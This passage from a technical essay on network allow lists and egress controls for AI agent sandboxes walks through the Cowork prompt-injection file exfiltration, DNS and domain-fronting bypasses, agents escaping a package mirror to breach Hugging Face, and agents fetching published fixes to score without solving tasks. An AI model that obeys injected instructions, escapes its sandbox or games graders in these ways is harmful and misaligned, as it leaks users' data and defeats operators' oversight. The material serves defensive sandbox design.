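For the web service, the developer can uncheck "Allow package managers" and list only registry.npmjs.org, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, plus any other hosts the build needs. The agent can still fetch from and push to its GitHub repository because that access doesn't depend on the list, which makes a short list much more practical.

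A company can't impose that list on every environment its developers create. An owner of the company's account can create a shared environment with the short list and make it the default, but shared environments don't replace developers' personal ones, according to Anthropic's documentation in July.

Companies that run cloud sessions on their own machines have to set their own network limits. They also supply their own git credentials unless they opt in to Anthropic's GitHub proxy, so moving a project from Anthropic's servers to their own can remove the repository limits described here.

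## How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, launched in January 2026. It had stronger isolation than Claude Code has on a developer's machine, and almost every outside domain was blocked. Two days after the launch, security researchers showed that a malicious document could make Cowork upload a user's files to a stranger's account. The upload went to Anthropic's API, which was on the allow list because Cowork needed it to work. Cowork did not limit which accounts could receive files through the API, whereas Anthropic's git proxy limits a coding session to particular repositories on a permitted code host.

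### One folder and one unavoidable domain

Cowork works on files in a folder that the user selects. Most of its users aren't programmers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on anyone's approval.

The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel and file system. The virtual machine could access only the selected folder and Claude's configuration folder on the computer. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine got a token with reduced rights, valid for one session.

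Limiting the agent to the selected folder protects cloud credential files and SSH keys well, because they are normally stored elsewhere. The agent can still read the files in that folder, even when Cowork mounts it as read-only, so only the network limit could keep them from leaking. That limit had to let the virtual machine reach at least api.anthropic.com, which the agent uses to contact the model.

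### The file that brought its own key

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak with a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates. The user gave Cowork a document that looked like guidance for analyzing such files but also contained hidden instructions and the researchers' API key, a credential that identifies the account making a request to Anthropic. Cowork followed the instructions without asking the user for approval. It uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers through Anthropic's Files API, which stored the file in the researchers' account, where they could open it.

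Willison (2026) covered the disclosure on January 14 in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic later credited an unnamed third party in its account of the incident, which Willison identified as the same leak.

Anthropic's proxy relayed the upload because its destination was on the list of approved domains. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not prevent this, because the attacker had supplied a credential, unlike the attackers behind the Nx malware.

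Anthropic had known about this route since October 25, 2025, when Johann Rehberger reported it in Claude's chat product, according to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its program, then said on October 30 that this had been a mistake and such leaks were in scope. Rehberger had suggested restricting the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is close to what Anthropic eventually built for Cowork. But Cowork launched eleven weeks after the report with the route still open, and in March, Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that Anthropic was still fixing it in the chat product.

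Rehberger found that Claude often refused the injected instructions, though not reliably, and that a readable API key in a document seemed to make refusal more likely. Anthropic therefore overstates its case when it argues that the model's own defenses couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the firm also got Opus 4.5, a stronger one, to leak customer records in a different scenario. PromptArmor gave no success rate for either demonstration. An attacker who can send many documents to many people gets many attempts, which makes success more likely. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that attacks in a public prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

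The leak would also have been hard to notice afterwards. Companies often run security software that monitors programs on employees' computers, but the isolation that contains Cowork also prevents this software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring and that when a manipulated agent sends data out, the log records only a successful, authorized API call.

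### An allow list as a grant of capabilities

Anthropic says it had thought of the allow list as a list of domains that Claude could safely connect to. After the leak, it concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function a client can reach there. Anthropic had allowed api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could use the model, but this also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

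The same reasoning applies to other common entries:

| Permitted domain | Why an operator adds it | What else a client can do there | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | To run the model | Upload files | The account whose key is in the request |
| registry.npmjs.org | To install packages | Publish a package | The publishing account, and everyone if the package is public |
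| github.com | To fetch code | Create a repository or post a comment | The repository's owner, and everyone if it is public |
| docs.google.com | To read company documents | Submit a form | Whoever created the form |
| *.amazonaws.com | To reach one storage area | Write to other customers' storage areas that accept the request | The owner of that storage area |
| hooks.slack.com | To post updates to a team | Post to any workspace whose webhook address the client has | That workspace |

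Without a check on accounts, api.anthropic.com adds a destination to the count of secrets and destinations for every account an attacker can open, even though it looks like a single destination.

Published security designs still assume that a list of approved domains controls where data can go. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare AI agents that lets its operations agents reach Anthropic's API, Slack's webhook address and Telegram's API. The paper argues that the agents therefore can't reach arbitrary webhook addresses, whatever instructions they receive. The list does block webhooks on other domains, but anyone can create a Slack webhook or a Telegram bot, so the list alone doesn't stop an agent from sending patient data to a stranger's workspace or bot.

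Anthropic's second lesson is that the components a company builds itself are usually the weakest. It says that its custom proxy failed while the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) did not. Anthropic also says that the sandbox "worked perfectly", which seems the more useful description, because the proxy enforced the rule it had been given and that rule was too broad. A reviewer looking for bugs in the proxy's code could easily have missed the problem, but would have had a better chance of finding it by asking what a stranger's API key could do at each permitted domain.

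### Tying each request to the session

Anthropic fixed the leak by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy decrypts each request to read its key, which is hidden by TLS encryption. It forwards requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for the session and rejects those with any other key, such as a key from a malicious document. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic was already deploying updates to the virtual machine.

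Checking the token covers all of the API's functions, whereas a rule against the upload path would cover only uploads. A manipulated agent may still upload a file, but only to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it.

The proxy also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetch, in which a server retrieves content from an outside address for a client. Such a request can be dangerous even with the correct token, because Anthropic's servers make the outside connection, and the virtual machine's allow list doesn't apply to them.

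Anthropic runs the API but didn't put the check on its servers, because nothing in the request shows that it came from somebody else's Cowork session. The server receives a valid key and a file for that key's account, exactly as it does when a customer uploads a document. Anthropic explains that the request's origin can be determined only in the virtual machine.

The check has to happen on the user's side, but not necessarily inside the virtual machine. A proxy elsewhere on the user's computer would also know which traffic came from Cowork. It would have an advantage if an attacker gained full control of the virtual machine, since a proxy inside presumably would not survive that. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive because they are enforced outside the virtual machine's kernel.

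The repair also covers only traffic from the virtual machine, and less of Cowork runs there than at launch. Anthropic moved the agent out because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine, while file tools, web fetches and local MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. A separate permission system and the organization's egress settings govern these last three. Administrators can turn off local MCP servers, which is worth doing if nobody needs them.

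### Services the operator doesn't control

Anthropic could tie requests to a session because it issues the tokens and runs the API. A company that lets agents use Slack, GitHub or npm does neither for those services, so it depends on the controls each one offers.

Some services let customers restrict which accounts can be used from their networks. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes this option for Enterprise plans and for organizations that use its API. The company's proxy adds a header listing the permitted organizations to every request for Claude, and Anthropic refuses requests that use another organization's account or API key. The server needs this header because it can't determine on its own where a request came from. This should have stopped the Cowork leak on a company network, provided the virtual machine's traffic passed through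 the proxy.

Cloudflare, which sells network security services, documents similar headers for Slack, Dropbox and ChatGPT. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, also includes one for GitHub.

These headers require TLS inspection. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, a guide for its government customers, explains that the proxy must replace any such header the client sent. If the proxy only adds its own, a client may be able to bypass the restriction, and nobody notices because ordinary traffic still works. The guide includes a test for this mistake. Requests without the header are unrestricted, so a laptop that leaves the company network is protected only if its traffic still goes through the proxy.

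An operator can also control which credential a request carries. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offers a sandbox whose firewall adds credentials to outbound requests and overwrites any the sandboxed code put in the same header. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that does this for 11 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. With either system, a request that has an attacker's key in that header reaches the service under the operator's account instead.

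Masking a credential with a placeholder doesn't give this protection, because the proxy has nothing to replace in a request that contains an attacker's key and no placeholder. Docker's experimental "custom secrets" replace placeholders, so they appear to have this gap.

Overwriting works only if the service reads the credential from the header that the proxy controls, so it doesn't stop uploads to a Slack webhook, whose address is the credential, or to a public form, which needs none. It also doesn't help if the operator's own account can publish. The Nx malware uploaded secrets to a public repository in the victim's account, so every request already carried the victim's own credential.

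### Questions to ask before adding a domain

An operator can turn these cases into a short review for each proposed entry:

1. **What can a client do there besides the task at hand?** Uploads, messages, publishing and server-side fetches all count, as do functions the service adds later.
2. **Can a stranger receive data there?** This could be through an account, a form, a storage area or a server under the same parent domain.
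3. **What decides who receives it?** It might be a key, an address or a name in the request, and code in the sandbox may be able to supply its own.
4. **Can the operator fix that choice from outside the sandbox?** A tenant header, an overwritten credential or a rule for one exact address might do it.
5. **If the data stays in the operator's own account, who can read it there?**

Suppose the team behind the web service wants its agent to post test results to Slack. Anyone with a Slack workspace can create an address on hooks.slack.com to receive messages. The webhook address determines the recipient, so overwriting a header won't help, and the team would have to permit only its own webhook's full address. It should also test whether Slack's workspace header applies to webhooks before relying on it. It would be simpler for the agent to write the results to a file and for a program outside the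 sandbox to post them. The domain then doesn't need to be on the agent's list, though the results could still contain something that not everyone in the channel should see.

PromptArmor's guide to allow lists, published in May, lists four questions: whether the service issues addresses that a user can monitor, whether an agent could submit data with an attacker's API key, whether it could submit data to a location the attacker controls, and whether an untrusted party owns the domain. The second describes the Cowork leak. A destination filter already checks the last, but that check alone would have approved api.anthropic.com.

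The guide is more useful for deciding whether to add a domain than for making a necessary one safe. For api.anthropic.com, the answer to its question about API keys is yes, but Cowork can't run without the domain. The guide advises adding only what the job requires and scoping it narrowly, so operators have to work out for themselves how to restrict accounts. Its questions also focus on places an attacker controls, so they could miss a public repository in the victim's own account, although another part of the guide warns about public repositories.

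PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products a company buys from other vendors, so it benefits when customers worry about those products. That is a reason for caution about how common such attacks are, which its demonstration doesn't show. It is a weaker reason to doubt the leak, which Anthropic confirmed and fixed, or the advice about particular domains, which an operator can check against each service's documentation.

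## How SplitBench checks that a connection goes to the allowed domain

Cowork's proxy enforced its rule correctly, but files still left because the rule was too broad. Enforcing a domain rule correctly is also hard, because the rule names a domain, such as registry.npmjs.org, while networks deliver traffic to numerical addresses. A connection includes a domain name only where a program has put one. In November, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues presented SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how SplitBench checks that a connection goes to the allowed domain.

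### Four identifiers for one destination

When npm downloads the newer library for the web service, its destination shows up in four places:

| Identifier | Where it appears | What a filter learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked-up name | The DNS query | Which name the program asked about, but not whether it connected |
| Network address | The connection itself | Which machine gets the traffic, but not which of its sites |
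| TLS server name | The start of the TLS handshake, unencrypted | Which site the program announced |
| Host header | The HTTP request, inside the encryption | Which site the program wants the server to answer for |

Normally the three names are all registry.npmjs.org, and the address is one that DNS returned for that name. But the program supplies all four values, and the protocols don't require them to match, so a filter that reads only one can't check the others.

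Products differ in which identifier they check. E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes for agents, matches the TLS server name on port 443 and the unencrypted Host header on port 80. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a filter that matches only the TLS server name, so an operator has to permit unencrypted HTTP by address. An allow list that names archive.ubuntu.com would therefore let the web service's build download PostgreSQL's client library over unencrypted HTTP in E2B's sandbox but not in Vercel's.

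### Addresses that change

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, has built-in network policies that match outside services by IP address. *Caging the Agents* lists this among the difficulties of its Kubernetes deployment. Content networks, which serve many companies' sites from shared servers, and load balancers, which spread requests over several machines, rotate their addresses. So somebody has to keep updating the policy or install a controller that follows DNS. An outdated address list can break the build when the registry moves, and it may permit connections to an address that now serves somebody else. Because addresses change, Narasimha prefers rules based on names.

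Support for such rules depends on who hosts the cluster. According to Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service includes them. Microsoft's service offers them as a paid add-on, which may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit). Amazon's network plugin doesn't support them, so operators have to install Cilium, an open-source alternative, or force traffic through an egress proxy.

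Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* explains how a rule based on a domain name works. The operator writes the domain name, and the cluster translates it into addresses using answers from its own DNS service. After an answer expires, the cluster rejects new connections to the old address but lets existing ones continue. A policy can cover at most 50 addresses, so Copilot's recommended list of 216 entries would probably not fit in one policy.

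The domain name therefore appears only in the policy, and the cluster still filters traffic by IP address. Domain rules also don't narrow what the same pod's address rules allow. Google Cloud and Vercel's firewall both allow traffic that matches either kind of rule, so one broad address range can let through connections to domains that aren't on the list.

*Connection Escrow* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for Kubernetes, in which the kernel holds each connection a pod opens until a verifier outside the agent's control allows or denies it. The decision is therefore based on the exact connection instead of an earlier lookup. The paper leaves the policy to the operator.

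### Many sites behind one address

Google's cloud APIs share a range of addresses, so a policy that permits compute.googleapis.com, which manages virtual machines, also lets the pod reach other Google Cloud APIs.

This affects one of Narasimha's sample policies. For Google's service, the policy permits a single googleapis.com host, which runs the model, and Narasimha describes this as limiting egress to the model endpoint. If that host uses the common range, as Google's documentation suggests, the pod can probably reach many other Google services too, perhaps including the storage host where any customer can keep files. Narasimha's paper also suggests that the operator could connect to the model through a private address or use VPC Service Controls, a Google feature that limits where data can flow through its APIs even when a program has valid credentials.

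A filter that reads the TLS server name can tell these services apart, because a program normally sends a different name for each. But the server may use the Host header to choose which site answers. If the two names differ and the server accepts the request, the request can reach a site the operator didn't permit. This is called domain fronting. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't block them by default because it doesn't decrypt ordinary permitted traffic.

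Vercel recommends permitting specific hostnames whose servers don't host anyone else's sites. When a build needs a host on a shared network, the operator can have the firewall decrypt traffic to that domain and set the Host header on every request to the permitted name, even if the program in the sandbox wrote a different one.

### Wildcards, aliases and redirects

Wildcards save an operator from listing every subdomain, but products differ in how many levels a wildcard matches. According to Docker's *Policy concepts*, a single asterisk matches one level of subdomains and a double asterisk matches any depth, while in Vercel and E2B a single asterisk matches any depth.

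| Where the operator writes `*.example.com` | Covers api.example.com? | Covers v2.api.example.com? | Covers example.com? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes | No | No |
| Docker | Yes | No | No |
| Vercel | Yes | Yes | No |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | No |

Moving a list from Google Cloud to Vercel therefore allows more domains without anyone noticing, as does moving one from Kiro to Copilot. Vercel also accepts a wildcard in the middle of a name. A rule for `www.*.com` would hardly restrict anything, because anyone who registers a .com domain could host a site that matches it.

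Aliases cause less trouble. A domain's DNS record can point to another name, often one that belongs to a content delivery network, and that name resolves to an address. In Google's system, the operator specifies the name the program asks for, and the cluster permits the address at the end of the chain.

When a site redirects a program, the program makes a second request, which the proxy should check exactly as it checked the first. For example, when a program requests a repository archive from github.com, GitHub returns an address on codeload.github.com, and the program opens a new connection there. If the operator has allowed only github.com, the download fails. This is inconvenient, but if the proxy let redirected connections through unchecked, any allowed site could send the program to a domain the operator hasn't allowed.

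### SplitBench's network design

An agent that finds a benchmark's answers online can pass without doing the work, which gives benchmark designers a separate reason to limit network access. Houlamy and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents searched for walkthroughs or installed a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

SplitBench runs the agent in one container and tests its work in others. A trusted component outside all of them holds the expected answers and decides whether the agent passed. The containers that run the tests have no network access, so the agent's code can't send out the test inputs it sees there. Traffic from the agent's own container can leave only through a relay to the model provider and, if the task permits any domains, an egress proxy.

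Each task has one list of permitted domains. Suppose a benchmark task asks the agent to repair the web service, and its list contains only registry.npmjs.org. The proxy would treat connections as follows:

| What the connection shows | Result |
|---|---|
| A name that is not on the list | Refused |
| registry.npmjs.org, but DNS gives an internal address | Refused |
| registry.npmjs.org, but the TLS server name is another host | Refused |
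| registry.npmjs.org, with a public address and a matching TLS server name | Forwarded |
| The same, but with another host inside the encrypted request | Forwarded, because the proxy can't see it |

The check for internal addresses is necessary because whoever controls a domain chooses the address it resolves to, and that address can be on the operator's network. The proxy may be able to reach machines there that the agent can't.

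According to Docker's *Network policies* in March 2026, Docker's proxy blocked private addresses by default but skipped the check for hosts that the operator had explicitly allowed, to save time. SplitBench applies the check to exactly those hosts. Firewall rules on the underlying machine also stop SplitBench's proxy and relay from reaching that machine or any private address, even if an attacker takes control of them.

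The address and TLS checks prevent an allowed name from hiding a different server, but not a different site behind that server. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't compare the Host header with the other names. Houlamy and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from these checks that an allowed name "cannot hide another destination". If a task permits a domain on a shared content network, the protection depends on whether that network rejects requests with mismatched names.

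The relay handles connections to the model provider, the one destination every agent needs. The provider's key stays in the relay, which attaches it to each request, so a program in the agent's container can't steal it. The relay's default settings let through only requests for the model's output, so it would stop an upload to the provider's file storage, which is how files left Cowork, regardless of whose key the request carried. It also stops one run from leaving files in a shared account for another run to find, and it keeps provider-run tools such as web search, whose traffic would never pass through the proxy, turned off.

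The paper's experiments provide little evidence about these network checks. Claude Opus 5.5 made 360 attempts to pass tasks without solving them, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. However, the researchers told it not to attack the relay or the proxy, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working on the test at all. Instead, the researchers reviewed the relay and proxy code themselves.

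The experiments do suggest that the restrictions cost honest agents little. The researchers ran two agents twice on 180 tasks from existing benchmarks, both in the original setup and under SplitBench:

| Agent's model | Tasks passed in the original setup | Tasks passed under SplitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 |

SplitBench changes more than network access, and an agent's results vary between runs, so the lower counts for GPT 6.1 Sol can't be attributed to the allow list.

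### Name lookup needs its own limit

A DNS lookup is also outbound traffic. The name goes to a DNS server, which may forward it to a server run by the domain's owner. A program can send out data in a lookup even if the policy blocks every connection that would follow. A default-deny policy has to cover lookups too, but several products don't do this by default.

| System with a list of permitted domains | Names that programs can look up |
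|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Any |
| Narasimha's sample policy for Cilium | Any |
| E2B | Any by default, but the operator can restrict lookups |
| Vercel | Only names that the domain rules permit |
| Docker, current version | Only names that the network policy permits |

Docker's sandbox used to be in the first group. *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in OSV's open database of software flaws, records that the sandbox applied its allow list to web traffic, but a separate DNS server answered lookups for any name. Docker fixed this in version 0.33.0, and its *Isolation layers* now describes an internal DNS service that enforces the network policy.

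E2B's default is looser than the table suggests, because once an operator lists a domain, E2B also permits all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, not just DNS lookups. The operator can choose other servers or permit none. With none, the listed domains still work if the operator adds their names to the sandbox's hosts file, a local table of names and addresses, because E2B itself connects each request to the domain named in the request. A build with a short, stable list of hosts can therefore do without DNS.

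Vercel restricts DNS lookups only if the policy contains domain rules. If the policy lists only permitted address ranges, programs can look up any name, even if every range is private. An operator who permits only the company's internal network may not realize that data can still leave through these lookups.

A proxy like SplitBench's is a natural place to enforce the limit, since it receives the domain name from the program and can refuse to look up any domain that isn't on the list. The operator should still test that a lookup made inside the sandbox fails, because Docker's flaw was in a DNS server that worked independently of the filter.

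Limiting lookups doesn't cover connections that an approved server makes on its own. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filtering could let data leave without the sandbox contacting an unapproved server. Vercel did not yet know how to fix the flaw.

### Docker's warnings about its own filter

Docker advises operators to treat network policies as one layer of security and relies mainly on the virtual machine around each sandbox. Its March documentation also gives two warnings about the filter. One is about broad domains such as github.com, and the May edition, *Policies*, repeats it.

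Domain fronting may also get past the filter if the proxy relays HTTPS traffic without decrypting it. Docker's documentation warns of this and calls it "inherent to HTTPS proxying", which is too pessimistic, because a proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the names or, like Vercel's, overwrite the one that doesn't match. According to the same documentation, Docker's own proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic by default so that it can add credentials, and it can't detect domain fronting only for hosts that the operator exempts from decryption. Operators will still need a few exemptions, because some programs accept only one particular certificate and fail when a proxy decrypts their traffic, but Docker recommends keeping them to a minimum.

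The names of Docker's settings were also misleading. In March, "allowlist mode" let the sandbox reach everything except what the operator had blocked, and "denylist mode" meant default deny, the opposite of what most security engineers would expect. An operator who chose allowlist mode for its name got an open network, which was also the default for new sandboxes.

By May, Docker had replaced the modes with three policies, Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced blocks any host that isn't on its list, which by default contains common development sites. Docker now warns that the default list includes broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover far more than AI services. It suggests removing entries that a project doesn't need.

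### Destinations and operations

Even if all four identifiers match and the proxy correctly establishes that the agent is connected to the npm registry, the policy permits every operation the registry offers, not just the library download the task needs. Houlamy and colleagues call this a semantic gap and acknowledge that SplitBench doesn't close it.

An agent could use a permitted site to read a published solution or to store data for a later run. It could also attack the service itself, as agents did with a package mirror in OpenAI's internal tests. The paper excludes misuse of a permitted service from SplitBench's guarantees. None of the eight grading setups it compares, including SplitBench, fully prevents such misuse.

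A permitted domain can give an agent access to a benchmark task's published answer. When the researchers had AI agents convert existing tasks to SplitBench, they told the agents to write a note wherever this was the case. In the attack tests, 12 of the 307 completed attempts passed using only answers that were already public, which the attacking agent had either found online or remembered from training. An allow list can't stop an agent from remembering answers, and it prevents the agent from finding them online only if no permitted site has them.

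The task's author can't always remove such a site, because the agent may need it for legitimate work. A code host can hold both a library the task requires and a repository containing the solution, and SplitBench's proxy has to allow both or neither. Rules for individual requests would reduce the problem, but Houlamy and colleagues leave them to future work.

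## Package mirrors and per-request rules in test and training environments

An operator can permit a single service, a package mirror, instead of maintaining a long allow list. A package mirror is a server inside the organization that fetches packages from public registries and stores them. Suppose a company tests coding agents on the web service and gives each agent a sandbox that can connect only to the mirror. `npm install` and `pip install` still work because the mirror fetches the packages they request, but the agent can't reach github.com or a stranger's server. Outsiders can't read what the mirror stores, so *d* appears to be 0 in the count of secrets and destinations.

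OpenAI used this arrangement for its cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, agents in those evaluations exploited flaws in the mirror's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, agents had already used the mirror's shared storage to message one another, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

### A mirror is software that needs patching

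A mirror that fetches packages on request needs its own internet access. An agent that takes control of the mirror gets that access too, so the real value of *d* depends on where the mirror can connect. If nobody has restricted the mirror's connections, *d* has no fixed limit.

The operator therefore has to patch the mirror as promptly as any public-facing server. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt its mirror after an outage in early July but left a weeks-old flaw in the machine's Linux kernel unpatched. Patching alone would not have been enough, because the agents also used a previously unknown flaw in the mirror.

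A second limit has to hold when the mirror fails. A firewall outside the mirror's machine can restrict its connections to the registries it copies from, much as SplitBench's firewall rules confine its proxy. The mirror also shouldn't hold credentials for other systems. OpenAI's report similarly says that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another". A restriction enforced by the mirror's own software isn't independent, since whoever controls the mirror controls it too.

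*Agent Sandboxing*, a post by the coding-agent company OpenHands, recommends giving agents no outbound path, even through a proxy, and copying only the packages they need into a private registry. The registry is still a network service and can have flaws. But if the operator fills it before the agents start, it needs no internet connection while they run, so an agent that takes it over gains much less. The drawback, which Codex users also run into, is that an agent may need another library after setup.

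### Shared write access turns downloads into messages

A mirror that accepts uploads from every sandbox is an example of Lampson's first kind of leak, storage that someone else can read later, even if the sandboxes are otherwise isolated from each other.

Training runs make the problem larger because they use many sandboxes. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small coding model with each attempt in its own container and 252 containers running at once on one machine. If 252 sandboxes could all write to and read from one store, there would be 252 × 251, or 63,252, pairs of sender and receiver. There would be none if each sandbox had its own storage, or if all of them could only download.

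Build tools rarely need to upload anything, so a mirror for test environments can refuse all uploads from sandboxes. This also makes monitoring easier, because the first attempted upload is already a violation and a security team does not have to decide which uploads are suspicious. According to Green, an internal OpenAI team saw such a signal in late May, when an agent was posting messages, but the company acted only when heavy traffic crashed the mirror in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

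Security engineer Horatau considers the whole incident an ordinary isolation failure. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) points out that the agents were isolated but could all reach one shared component that had network access. OpenAI's changes largely fit that diagnosis. CyberScoop reports that the company will restrict network access in testing, isolate risky projects, and increase its monitoring of models' reasoning.

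### Avalon-M1's rules for individual requests

A mirror offers every client the same packages. Some tasks call for access to fewer packages, while others may need a model file or toolchain that the mirror doesn't carry. A proxy that allows or blocks individual requests can be configured for each task.

*Avalon-M1*, a paper from General Reasoning (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), describes such a proxy. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organizations of up to nine agents. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The training covered 147 environments, each a set of tasks with a grader.

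The agents in one organization share a root shell, so they have administrator rights inside the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and enforce the egress policy with a proxy outside it and a Kubernetes network policy.

Many environments have no network access at all. For the rest, the proxy applies a policy with three parts, in this order:

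1. **The environment's own rules.** Each one allows or denies requests by host, path and HTTP method.
2. **Presets for common registries.** These cover PyPI, npm, Ubuntu packages, Go modules, Rust packages and toolchains, and the servers from which Hugging Face delivers files.
3. **Default deny.** The proxy refuses everything else.

The proxy decrypts and checks each request. When it refuses one, it immediately returns an error with the reason, so a build tool fails at once instead of waiting for a reply that will never come. The organizations work under a time limit, and waiting would use up part of it.

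The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs requests that a policy would refuse but lets them through. An operator can use it to find the hosts a build needs before enforcing a new policy. This matters more in training than in ordinary use, because if a rule blocks a legitimate installation and the grader then gives the attempt a zero, the model learns as if its own work had been bad. Zarov and colleagues warn about false zeros in general.

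### When a registry supplies the answer

In training, as in benchmarks like SplitBench, the operator must also keep the agent from getting the task's solution. Many coding tasks are based on bugs that open-source maintainers fixed years ago, and the fixes are public. A limit on HTTP methods like the one in Codex doesn't prevent this, because an agent can download the fix with an ordinary GET request.

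Avalon-M1's agents found solutions in several places. Some environments had copied a project's full version history into the sandbox, including the commit that fixed the bug. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories so that the agent could reach nothing later than the task's starting point. In one audit after that repair, 24 of 66 sessions on a set of tasks called OpenSWE fetched the repository or the proposed fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another set, SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores involved network fetches.

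The gap in scores is too wide to be explained by easier tasks in those sessions, although the paper doesn't compare the same tasks with and without access. Removing the fix from the disk achieved little while the agent could still download it, which shows why file and network limits have to cover the same secrets.

Blocking the code host isn't enough, because package registries also distribute source code. Go's public module proxy can supply any later commit of a public project as if it were a release, and forks (copies of the project under other owners) carry the same version labels. For the Go tasks in SWE-rebench V2, the policy therefore denies every module path belonging to the task's project or its forks, and these rules come before the preset that allows Go modules. In machine learning environments, the policy permits PyPI and model downloads from Hugging Face but denies Hugging Face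 datasets, which may contain the answers.

No domain list, including SplitBench's, could express either rule.

### Six requests from a Python task

Suppose a training task asks the agent to fix a bug in a Python library, here called `samplelib`. The library's maintainers have since released a corrected version on PyPI. The agent needs other packages from PyPI to run the tests. The operator could write this policy, in which `**` stands for any text and the first matching rule decides:

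```
1  deny   any method  pypi.org                /simple/samplelib/**
2  deny   any method  files.pythonhosted.org  /**/samplelib-*
3  allow  GET         pypi.org                /simple/**
4  allow  GET         files.pythonhosted.org  /packages/**
5  deny   any method  any host                any path
```

Rules 3 and 4 do the work of a PyPI preset. Six requests would fare as follows:

| Request | Purpose | Deciding rule | Result |
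|---|---|---|---|
| GET pypi.org/simple/psycopg2/ | Find the versions of a database package | 3 | Allowed |
| GET files.pythonhosted.org/packages/…/psycopg2-2.9.10.tar.gz | Download that package | 4 | Allowed |
| GET pypi.org/simple/samplelib/ | Find the versions of the library under repair | 1 | Refused |
| GET files.pythonhosted.org/packages/…/samplelib-2.4.tar.gz | Download the corrected library | 2 | Refused |
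| POST upload.pypi.org/legacy/ | Publish a package | 5 | Refused |
| GET github.com/…/samplelib/pull/812.diff | Read the published fix | 5 | Refused |

A plain allow list with the same two hosts would have given the same result for four of these requests. Only the third and fourth need path rules, and both would reveal the answer if allowed.

Rule 1 has to come before rule 3, because otherwise rule 3 would match the request for `samplelib` first. Rule 2 is also necessary, because an agent that knows a file's address can download the file without consulting the index. Rule 2 matches the file's name at the end of the address, so it can pick out one package on PyPI's file host, which the URL rules in Copilot's custom list can't do.

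Rules 1 and 2 can also break a legitimate build. If one of the test packages depends on `samplelib`, pip will look for it on PyPI and fail, unless the task's setup has already installed the unrepaired version.

This policy is weak because it denies hosts by default but allows any package that isn't explicitly denied. The rules would permit a copy of `samplelib` published under another name, or another package that includes the corrected code. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody complains when a rule forbidding access is missing, so if the operator forgets to deny a fork, the only sign is a suspiciously good score.

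A mirror could instead hold only package versions released before the task's starting commit. The corrected release would then not be there under any name, and the operator wouldn't need to know about every fork. Someone would have to build a mirror for each starting date, or one that filters by date, and it would still need the protections that OpenAI's mirror lacked.

Network rules also address only some of the undeserved scores. Zarov and colleagues found 14 environments where an agent could recover the solution from files, version history, registries or similar sources, and 60 that revealed part of the answer through their own feedback, error messages or metadata. Liu and colleagues found that in 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks they checked, a plausible but wrong repair earned full marks because the tests were too loose.

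### Changing the policy after setup

Setting up the `samplelib` task requires access that the agent shouldn't have, such as access to GitHub to clone the project. Codex turns off internet access after setup. Avalon-M1's proxy instead applies a broader policy during setup, and the environment switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command.

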